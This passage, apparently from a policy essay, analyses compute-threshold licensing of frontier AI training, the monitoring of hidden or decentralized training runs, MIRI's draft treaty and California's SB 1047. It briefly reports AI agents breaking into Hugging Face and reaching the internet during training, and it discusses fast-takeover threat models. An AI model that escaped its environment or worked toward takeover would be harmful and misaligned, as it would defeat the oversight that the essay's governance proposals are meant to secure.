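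Holding power would take much more than seizing it. A system that had to manage supply chains, direct people and respond to governments for months would make millions of decisions, many of them impossible to check in advance. It could not afford $70 of reasoning for each, and parallel attempts would help little.

AI research is the most relevant case for a fast takeover. Suppose 10,000 automated researchers each finish one long task a day, using the higher amount of compute per task. After 100 days they have finished a million tasks and used 10^26 FLOP, as much as the training run that the license was meant to stop. A developer with enough chips for that run also has enough for the researchers. The license would change how the company uses its data center without limiting the capabilities it reaches, provided that a system built this way is as good at research as the larger model would have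 been. Nobody has shown that it is. The estimate of how much extra compute at run time can replace training compute comes from benchmarks with answers that a computer can check, whereas a research idea may take weeks of experiments to prove right or wrong.

### What a limit on large runs still achieves

Defenders of compute limits reply that gains made after training build on the abilities a model already has, and that a limit on training keeps those abilities low. The recent measurements support them. On the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before using its budget of 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues suspect it had reached the limit of its ability. Three later models were still improving when the tokens ran out. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models also leveled off earlier than most of the newer ones.

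Older AI systems also show that training can reduce the need for search. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched more than 100 million positions a second, using rules that people had written by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go, a more complex game, while examining far fewer positions, because training had taught it which moves were worth considering. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney derive a general pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Each additional ten points or so then costs ten times as much as the last, so someone with a weak model runs out of money early.

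A limit on training lowers what later methods can reach and makes it more expensive to get there. But the same results weaken the case for relying on a license once an agency has approved a large run. Stronger models gain more from extra compute, so the largest model a regulator has approved is also the one most able to surprise it. The argument for limiting training also doesn't apply to models that already exist, including the dozens above 10^25 FLOP that nobody had to license.

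### Building later gains into the limit

An agency can allow for later gains by setting its limit below the level it actually fears:

limit = dangerous level ÷ (expected later gain × algorithmic gain)

- The limit is the largest run that may go ahead without review.
- The dangerous level is the training compute at which a model built with today's methods, and used in the ordinary way, would be too dangerous.
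- The expected later gain is the compute-equivalent gain from inference, scaffolding and cheap further training.
- The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better training methods will cut the compute needed before the agency next revises its limit.

The table assumes, for illustration, that the dangerous level is 10^28 FLOP. It uses a threefold algorithmic gain each year, the rate *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives for reaching a fixed level of capability on the most demanding tests.

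| Assumption about later gains | Later gain | Years between revisions | Algorithmic gain | Limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical enhancement of 2023 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6.7 × 10^26 |
| Best enhancements of 2023 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Heavy use of inference | 100 | 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Heavy use of inference | 100 | 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Heavy use of inference in math or coding | 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

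The limits differ by a factor of 600, although the dangerous level is the same in every row. Heavy inference with a revision every two years gives a limit close to the EU's threshold, and the gains in math and coding give one close to MIRI's ban, although neither group derived its number this way. The right row depends on how many tasks a takeover would take. A gain of at least 100 is appropriate if a few thousand tasks would be enough, but 5 or 20 is reasonable if it would take hundreds of millions, because nobody could pay for heavy reasoning on all of them.

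The formula can easily count the same gain twice. Epoch AI's best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold a year already includes gains from post-training, so an agency that used it here would divide by some of the later gains twice. The dangerous level also includes much of the later gain if testers found it by giving models huge budgets and excellent scaffolds. An agency should therefore record the test conditions behind its dangerous level and divide only by the gains those conditions left out.

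A wider margin also means more applications, so past some point it is better to keep a moderate limit and watch what happens to the approved models.

### Renewing the license when the model improves

A license could cover the model only as the agency tested it. The license would record the token budget, the scaffold, the number of agents working together and the scores, and the holder would have to reapply before going far beyond them.

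After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint. It reported that this checkpoint did better on hacking tasks and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. A license for the training run alone would not have required anyone to test the newer checkpoint.

Three triggers for license renewal seem practical: a new checkpoint, a plan to spend more than ten times the tested budget on a task, and a doubling of the length of task the model can complete. Under the third, a model approved when it could complete two-hour tasks would need renewal once it could complete four-hour tasks, well before it reached the 14 hours that AISI measured with the larger budget. The agency would need several tests because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, so a single test could miss a real improvement.

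Evaluators need to test models with large token budgets, even though this is expensive. AISI and the testing company Irregular concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that tests reveal what recent models can do in hacking only when the token budget is large. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. Until those methods work, the license could require developers to pay for one full test at a very large budget each time they apply.

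Renewal is the most useful of the remedies for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the agency can still order the developer to withdraw the model. But it works only if somebody notices the capability gain that should trigger it. If a customer finds a much better scaffold, the developer may learn of it only from usage records. If the model's own agents find one during internal research, the improvement may feed into the next model within days. Renewal takes weeks, which is too slow for the fastest takeover scenarios.

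### Limiting the compute spent on use

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into its training equivalent and adding it to the training total. The 10^24 model from the example above would then count as a 10^26 model and need the same approval as any model of that size. They admit that this would be hard to enforce in math and coding, where extra inference saves so much training compute that a regulator would have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

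The rule also treats inference as a fixed property of the model, but one customer may use 1,000 times the normal amount on a problem while everyone else uses very little. It would be strange to license the model again because of that customer. A cap on tokens per task doesn't separate the dangerous uses either. No model that AISI tested could complete one of its simulated attacks with fewer than 30 million tokens, but a routine software test allows 16 million, and any cap would restrict programmers long before it affected most attackers.

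A limit on whole projects would work better. A law could require approval for any single project above 10^26 FLOP, whether it trains a model or runs one. A million long research tasks at 10^20 FLOP each would total 10^26 FLOP and occupy a data center as visibly as a training run does. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) recommended something related in January 2025, when returns from larger pre-training runs seemed to be shrinking. It called for regulators to monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms as well as the scale of training, since rules tied to scale alone would miss progress from reasoning.

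Such a law would have to define a project. Ordinary use of a popular chatbot exceeds 10^26 FLOP in total, but it consists of unrelated requests from millions of people, and nobody wants to license it. A company's use of AI to improve its own AI is easier to single out, because it has one budget and one aim. It is also the use most likely to start a fast takeover. The law would miss the other dangerous case, a few thousand expensive tasks aimed at important computer systems, because they would look like any other customer's work.

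### Duties on people who modify models

A legislature could instead make whoever improves a model responsible for the result. For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting the added compute toward the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the compute used in the original training. They chose that figure because a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% fall, the smallest they consider reliably detectable, takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more.

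This is a reasonable way to detect a disguised training run, but it measures average error, and later gains are often narrow. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case where fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved results on some tasks. A developer could stay far below 15% and still teach a model to hack.

Scaffolding is even harder to regulate this way because almost anybody can write it. Hu and co-authors, eight researchers mostly at Chinese universities, combined five simple components into a scaffold that recovered most of the gain from Claude Code and OpenCode. Requiring a license for such work would cover a large share of the world's programmers. Davidson and co-authors warned in 2023 that a wide range of actors could enhance a frontier model.

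Of those who might modify a model after training, the original developer matters most for takeover risk. It has unrestricted access to the model, the most compute and usually the best internal tools, and it is already under license. Most of the benefit therefore comes from requiring the developer to report its own improvements, including those it never sells.

### Monitoring at the time of use

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI while it is in use, including counting tokens, identifying customers, filtering answers, limiting how fast customers can send requests, confining an agent's tools to an isolated environment and switching a model off. Fifteen already have a commercial basis at major providers, meaning that companies sell or operate something of the kind, though not necessarily something a regulator could rely on. Two more could be ready within about three years, two need further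 research, and one is speculative.

Ansari then assessed how well each of the 20 mechanisms would work against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but against a deployer with the resources of a state, 17 are inadequate and three are partly effective. Those three are secure hardware that certifies which model is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools, and limits on the rate of requests. A state can run the model on its own machines, where it controls the filters, the records and the off switch.

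These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two, but did not check the ratings of how well the mechanisms work against opponents. The conclusion about states is still convincing, because it follows from who owns the computers.

In the ratings, Ansari marked 45 of the 60 combinations in which the opponent is the model's own developer as not applicable, since most of these tools exist to control customers. This is a gap because a fast takeover would probably begin inside the developer. A license can partly fix this by requiring the company to apply the same tools to its own staff and agents and to let the agency read the records. That would be much less intrusive than monitoring the public. Ansari points out that a regulator's inspection of individual queries would be closer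 to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

### Models whose weights are public

All these remedies depend on someone controlling the computers where the model runs, and no one controls all of them once the developer publishes the weights. The developer can't count tokens, refuse a customer or withdraw a dangerous version, and it has no reliable way of learning that someone in another country has built a better scaffold. Even if it complies with its license, it can't control what capabilities others add to the model.

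At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face platform listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or altered versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Scaffolds are also spreading to ordinary computers. *Mingbird* (2026) describes one that helps models with only 2 to 4 billion weights complete real tasks on a Windows machine.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Ansari distinguishes controls inside the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse, from controls outside them, such as a separate filter or a limit on each account. Someone who has the weights can train away the first kind and avoid the second by running the model on their own hardware.

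A public model can also help train other models. In one reinforcement learning experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, a new system that learned from existing ones matched a system trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps, then outperformed it by 42%.

In December 2025, AISI put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, the agency has less than a year before a new ability spreads from closed models, where somebody can monitor its use, to open ones. Limited access to compute still gives the public some protection, because a person with a few chips can run a powerful model but can't run 10,000 copies of it or use a billion tokens on every problem. It gives no protection against a state or a large company.

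The safety margin should be much wider for a model whose weights will be public, because the model never comes up for renewal and the margin has to cover every capability anyone will ever add to it. When the agency judges a particular application, it knows the developer's methods and can leave algorithmic gains out of the margin. Suppose again that the dangerous level is 10^28 FLOP. A model that stays on the developer's servers and comes up for renewal each year might need a margin of 5, which allows a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. For a public model, a margin of 100 would limit the run to 10^26 FLOP, and the margin of 1,000 that applies in math and coding would limit it to 10^25 FLOP.

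An agency could therefore approve a run on condition that the weights stay private, and decide about publication once the model is finished. This would have drawbacks. Thomson Reuters could adapt a strong model for legal work at modest expense only because the Chinese developer of Qwen3.5 had published it, and outside researchers study public models in ways that no company allows with its private ones. The condition would also do little if the weights were easy to steal, since an agency can't control a stolen copy through license renewal any more than a published one. A developer that wants the smaller margin should first have to show that its security is good enough to keep the weights private.

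## Finding unlicensed runs at home and abroad

A developer could evade a training license by never applying for one, or by applying and then using more compute than it declared. Koopmanschap and Barten divide catching such developers into three problems: keeping known data centers within the rules, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the detailed measures concern known data centers. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three to fail, as better algorithms let dangerous runs fit into smaller buildings.

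### Checking a declared run

The simplest check is to calculate a run's compute in several ways. Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest asking for separate estimates based on the hardware and the model's design, then comparing both with the electricity the run consumed. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so the researchers would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. That tolerance is too generous for a license, because a developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, report 9 × 10^24 by one method and stay within it. Regulators could run these checks today, but they would catch a careless developer more easily than one that falsified every figure consistently.

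Cloud companies can provide independent evidence. To bill a customer, they already record how many chips it rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. A customer using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks is almost certainly doing a large training run, and multiplying the number of chips by the rental time gives an upper limit on the run's size. The records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as at Google. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer these records as proof of compliance. A licensing law could require them as a condition of the license.

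### Finding a run nobody declared

An agency could start by identifying who has enough chips for a large training run. Banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and a government could require the same of cloud companies. Executive Order 14110 called for this for foreign customers training highly capable models. It also required companies to report any cluster that could exceed 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster that large could be found without a report, so a licensing agency would need a much lower threshold.

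New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An agency could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data center.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. After allowing for smaller companies that investigators could probably identify, they estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be, since Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites.

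Data centers are visible in satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program he built to spot data centers in satellite images, and it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use power steadily day and night.

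How much a hidden site matters depends on how long it would take to pass the licensing threshold. The table assumes H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed.

| Chips at the site | Can outsiders find it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, and it is hard to hide | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner conceals it | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months |
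| 1,000 | Rarely | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 100 | Almost never from outside | 8 months | 6 years | 64 years |

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the sites that satellites miss are too slow to matter much. At 10^25, a patient developer could finish an unlicensed run in a building that looks like a small clinic, and at 10^24, a container of chips would be enough. So an agency that lowers its threshold to keep up with better algorithms also makes evasion easier.

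The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

People are the best source of information about a concealed site. A large run needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. A 2019 EU directive already protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act applies it to AI companies. Erben and colleagues would extend this protection to the staff of cloud companies.

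They also suggest looking more closely at models that perform far better than expected from their declared compute. This could expose a dishonest developer, but only after the model had been trained, and it could cast suspicion on a developer that had found a better algorithm.

### Telling training from inference

Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Most may be answering customers' requests, which needs no license, and an operator could hide a training run among that work.

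Training and inference use electricity in different patterns, and an inspector can measure the difference from outside the chip. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a model. A program learned what those recordings looked like and flagged anything unlike them. It caught nearly all the hidden training, usually within seconds, including training disguised in ways it had never seen. Detectors that learn from examples of training are easier to fool. Kimpson cites two from 2026 that were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions but caught less than half of the training when it was disguised in certain ways.

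The method fails if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the chip's normal work, because the program then learns to treat training as normal and raises no alarm when it happens later. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip during the recording. Kimpson also tested the method on a single chip running a very small model, a far smaller setup than a data center with 100,000 chips.

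Researchers are working on ways for an operator to prove that a cluster ran no undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method based on the data entering and leaving the cluster, meant to convince a distrustful auditor. Chips could also keep tamper-resistant logs of their own activity, but Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that the technology was not available. Scher and colleagues expect that making such controls robust against a competent government would take two to five years. Until then, an agency would have to depend on inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to check the results.

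Reinforcement learning makes all of this harder, because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that monitors can currently tell training from inference, but warns that the difference may fade as the two converge. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training needs far more communication than inference. That should work well against pre-training but less well against reinforcement learning, because copies of a model attempting separate tasks need little communication until it is time to update the weights.

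### Training spread over many sites

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several data centers. In decentralized training, many people contribute chips over the internet and nobody is in overall control.

Big companies have done the largest training runs that span several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data center, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, partly because few places can supply enough electricity for a frontier run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare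 — yet* points out that such sites are easy to track. Splitting a run across a dozen sites wouldn't make it much harder to track, because each site would average more than 800 megawatts, over 80 times the size at which Clymer's program found every data center.

Decentralized training is a much bigger problem for a regulator. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the groups regularly combine their results. They used to do this after every step, which required a very fast network. Newer methods let the groups train separately for longer and can cut communication by a factor of 500. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, combined its copies only once every 38 minutes.

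INTELLECT-1 trained on a trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 10^10 × 10^12). In March, *Covenant-72B* (2026) described a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. The run was substantially larger than any earlier one over globally scattered computers. If it also used a trillion tokens, it took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, one twenty-third of the EU's threshold. Other groups have continued this work, and *Agora* (2026) presented another open, internet-scale method in July.

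Decentralized training runs are still far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest runs before Covenant-72B had used about 1,000 times less compute than more centralized ones. The hardware is also unreliable. *Agora* notes that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even on the company's own well-run chips.

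But an evader only needs to pass the threshold unnoticed, not reach the frontier. Suppose someone bought 1,600 H100s for about $50 million and put 16 in each of 100 buildings. Running at half their peak speed, the chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months, ignoring the efficiency lost to slow connections between buildings. The evader could instead rent from several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest customer. The companies might recognize the pattern if they compared traffic and internet addresses, but Kryś and colleagues find that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

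Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips especially well because slow connections between them do little to prevent it. The hardest case for an agency is therefore probably a group that downloads a strong open model and improves it this way at many small sites. Nobody appears to have done this well yet. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training an existing reasoning model further over the internet, and the result seems to have performed worse than the original, although scattered training may not be the reason.

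An agency that did find such a run might not be able to stop it. A fully decentralized network has no operator the agency could order to shut it down, and when one computer drops out, the others reorganize and continue. No project was fully decentralized by mid-2025, but several were aiming to be. Kryś and colleagues still expect control of chips to matter, because decentralized training doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, and companies with huge clusters can use the same methods.

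### The institutions in MIRI's draft agreement

A national license doesn't bind developers abroad, so Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain only about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues can't say how much longer it would then take to build superintelligence.

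Their draft agreement would put the United States and China jointly in charge, through an executive council that other powerful countries could join later. Either of the two could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system. For runs large enough to need approval, the developer would have to hand over its training code and data for review. Inspectors from both countries would then have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list.

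Any cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move the smaller ones into such facilities. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Chips would have to be switched off if inspectors couldn't verify how they were being used. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because few individuals own that many, but admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

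The draft would limit research on more efficient training of general models, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

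Measures to keep training methods from spreading have precedents in nuclear weapons policy. An American law of 1946 made weapons data secret by default, and a program set up in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But a country that learns how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which leaves physical traces. A new training method can fit in an email, and it would work on chips its recipient already has.

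To catch violations, governments would share intelligence and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours. Under the draft, the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Blocking an inspection would make the other country suspicious but wouldn't stop the run.

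### Why governments might refuse

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips. Their monitoring is meant to overcome that mistrust but probably can't remove it. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would exceed the compute limit in MIRI's ban in two days, but it would need about three years to match the compute behind Grok-3, a model from early 2025. A secret project would therefore gain little from one hidden site unless it also had much better algorithms, and this is the strongest argument for the research limits.

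A country could also break the agreement openly by taking over its own monitored data centers. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. Other governments would know at once but have only weeks to respond. The draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions, which usually take longer than that, and allows countries to go further to disrupt the project. Destroying the chips would give everyone years of warning. Scher and colleagues considered this but decided the benefits of running today's models were worth the risk.

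Some people would object to the monitoring even if it worked. Inspectors could look at all the data behind a run, which might include medical records or trade secrets. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement could leak sensitive information, and that a government could abuse the power to centralize chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but much less so to those who think it is decades away and would have to live with the surveillance in the meantime.

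They also concede that the agreement would give up useful AI, cost companies and investors money, and end the American lead. The research limits would probably do more damage than they hope. A method that trains a medical model with less compute will often work on a general one, so officials would have to judge many projects individually, and cautious researchers might avoid the field. Restricting research on training spread across many sites would also block some useful applications, such as hospitals training a shared model without sending patient records to a central company.

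The most serious objection is that rivals won't stop, and Scher and colleagues accept that there was no political will for their proposed agreement when they wrote it in 2025. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding limits as trust grows. A national licensing agency could help, because another government would want to see chip records and cloud reports, among other things, before it agreed to anything.

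The objection is also weaker against licensing than against a pause. If each review took eight weeks and developers did nothing else while they waited, about three reviews would use up a six-month lead. Developers can do much of the preparation for a run during its review, so they should lose less time than that. Refusing a run that every American company wants to do would shrink the lead much more, and without an agreement with other countries, the refusal might delay that run by only about six months.

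## Writing pre-training duties into law: California's SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, is the fullest attempt so far to impose duties on developers before a training run starts. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its drafters had to solve many of the problems involved in writing a training license, and a licensing bill would probably meet the same objections.

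### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer made the cost estimate, so it could work out before the run whether the bill applied. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and owed the same duties.

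The cost condition set the effective threshold in 2024. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute figures every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million figure, which would have risen with inflation.

If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, a run costing just under $100 million in 2026 could use 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, that run would produce a model that would have needed about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2024, 18 times what $100 million bought then. The agency could have lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP without covering any more models, because runs under $100 million would still have been exempt. A licensing statute that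 copied this cost clause would get weaker every year, and its agency could not prevent this.

The fine-tuning rules also had a gap for cheaper copies. A copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations was supposed to count as a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer had to consider the harm it might do. But the definition also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, which bought about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 2024 prices. Read literally, it covered only copies fine-tuned with between 1.4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. It would have missed Thomson Reuters' adaptation of an open model, which cost less than $450,000. A court might have ignored the drafting mistake, or decided that a lightly tuned copy was still the original covered model.

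### What a developer owed before training

SB 1047 would have required developers to protect a model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification before they started training it. The protections had to be "reasonable" and suit the model's risks, including the risk from highly skilled, well-resourced attackers such as government hackers. Belfield found the same year that no AI company had reached even the level of security that would probably keep out criminal gangs. Depending on how courts interpreted "reasonable", the bill could therefore have stopped every frontier developer from training or let them all continue with the security they already had.

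The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. This meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer first had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not define "promptly." In September 2026 OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a job whose agent had reached the internet, and its newer system takes 35 seconds. A lawyer could call either time prompt, so a license should set a time limit.

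The longest duty was to write a safety and security protocol and follow it. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was complying. It had to describe:

- how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," which included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
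- how those tests allowed for later modifications, including fine-tuning, new tools and the removal of safeguards;
- how they dealt with the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model;
- the conditions under which the developer would shut everything down.

The second and third items are unusually farsighted for 2024. They required a developer to consider scaffolding and AI systems building their successors before the run began, although the developer decided how much consideration was enough. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's attorney general, who could ask for the full version.

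No state official would have had to approve a developer's protocol or protections, so the developer could have started training as soon as they were in place. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance, but not individual training runs. If a developer skipped a duty, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it, but the state would have had to notice and prove the violation during training.

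### What it owed before using or releasing the model

More duties applied before the developer used the model for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law, so they covered internal use as well as public release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the bill prohibited using or releasing the model.

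The laws that followed contain nothing as strong. The prohibition also improved on a rule covering only release, because it applied to use inside the company. But the bill let developers judge for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable, and let them send the attorney general their signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after first using the model. The prohibition's exception for training and evaluation would also have excluded both of OpenAI's 2026 incidents, since one happened during training and the other during an evaluation. The bill's pre-training duties would have applied to both if the models were large enough.

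SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have required companies that ran very large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion on compute could have owed $100 million for its first violation. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the attorney general could get only a court order against a careless developer that had caused no harm. The fines would have deterred ordinary carelessness. The bill's valuable defenses against a fast takeover were its security and shutdown duties, because they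 didn't depend on a court acting afterward.

### The safety determination that legislators dropped

As first drafted, the bill had developers decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about it. This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. Developers that could do this were exempt from many of the bill's duties. Others could still train the model, but first needed a shutdown capability and other protections.

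By April 2024, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) called this determination a "limited duty exemption," a more accurate name because it had never been permission to train. The legislature later required "reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't have a hazardous capability, instead of requiring that the possibility be ruled out. In June, a California State Assembly committee proposed eliminating the exemption, as one of several amendments meant to clarify and strengthen the bill.

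The exemption was hard to defend. Forecasts of particular abilities are so unreliable that an honest developer could rarely have used the exemption for a model larger than any before. A careless developer could have used a mistaken forecast to skip precautions meant to protect people when forecasts are wrong. Without the exemption, every covered model needed a shutdown capability and a protocol, regardless of its developer's forecast. The same principle would suit a license. Regulators could add precautions in response to a worrying forecast, but they shouldn't waive the basic ones because of a reassuring forecast.

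In August legislators also lowered the standard that developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care," partly on advice from the AI company Anthropic. The original standard required good grounds to think the model was safe, while the new one required only that the developer act carefully, so a developer could comply and still produce a very dangerous model. Courts would have judged a developer's care partly by comparing its protocol with those of developers with similarly powerful models, which would have helped a careless company if the whole industry had been careless.

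Anthropic's chief executive then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Many others in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, still opposed it, as Gluck (2024) recounted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

### Newsom's objection to size

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe and wrote that a California-only law might well be justified. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and compute instead of by the risks they actually posed, and that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered.

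Mowshowitz put that second passage in bold in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and told people to read it again. Taken literally, the passage is a reason to cover more models. Legislators could have addressed it by adding a clause, as the Biden administration did when it set a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data.

So far, the most alarming models have been large ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, the agent that reached the internet during training, and the first model to receive OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking all came from OpenAI, one of the richest developers in the world. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train them, but SB 1047 would very probably have covered most of them. No small specialized model appears to have done anything comparable.

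Newsom's argument is much better over a longer period. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute, and the best open models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025. Newsom also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. The yearly update of the compute figures was meant to do that, but the fixed cost condition would have prevented the update from working. A size threshold is therefore a poor long-term defense against misuse by criminals, who can wait for a cheap model. It is a better defense against sudden takeover, because the first system able to overpower people is likely to come from a very large run.

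Newsom's later actions suggest that the bill's focus on size was not his decisive objection. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

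Since then, nobody has settled which models such laws should cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models with unnecessary rules.

### A false sense of security

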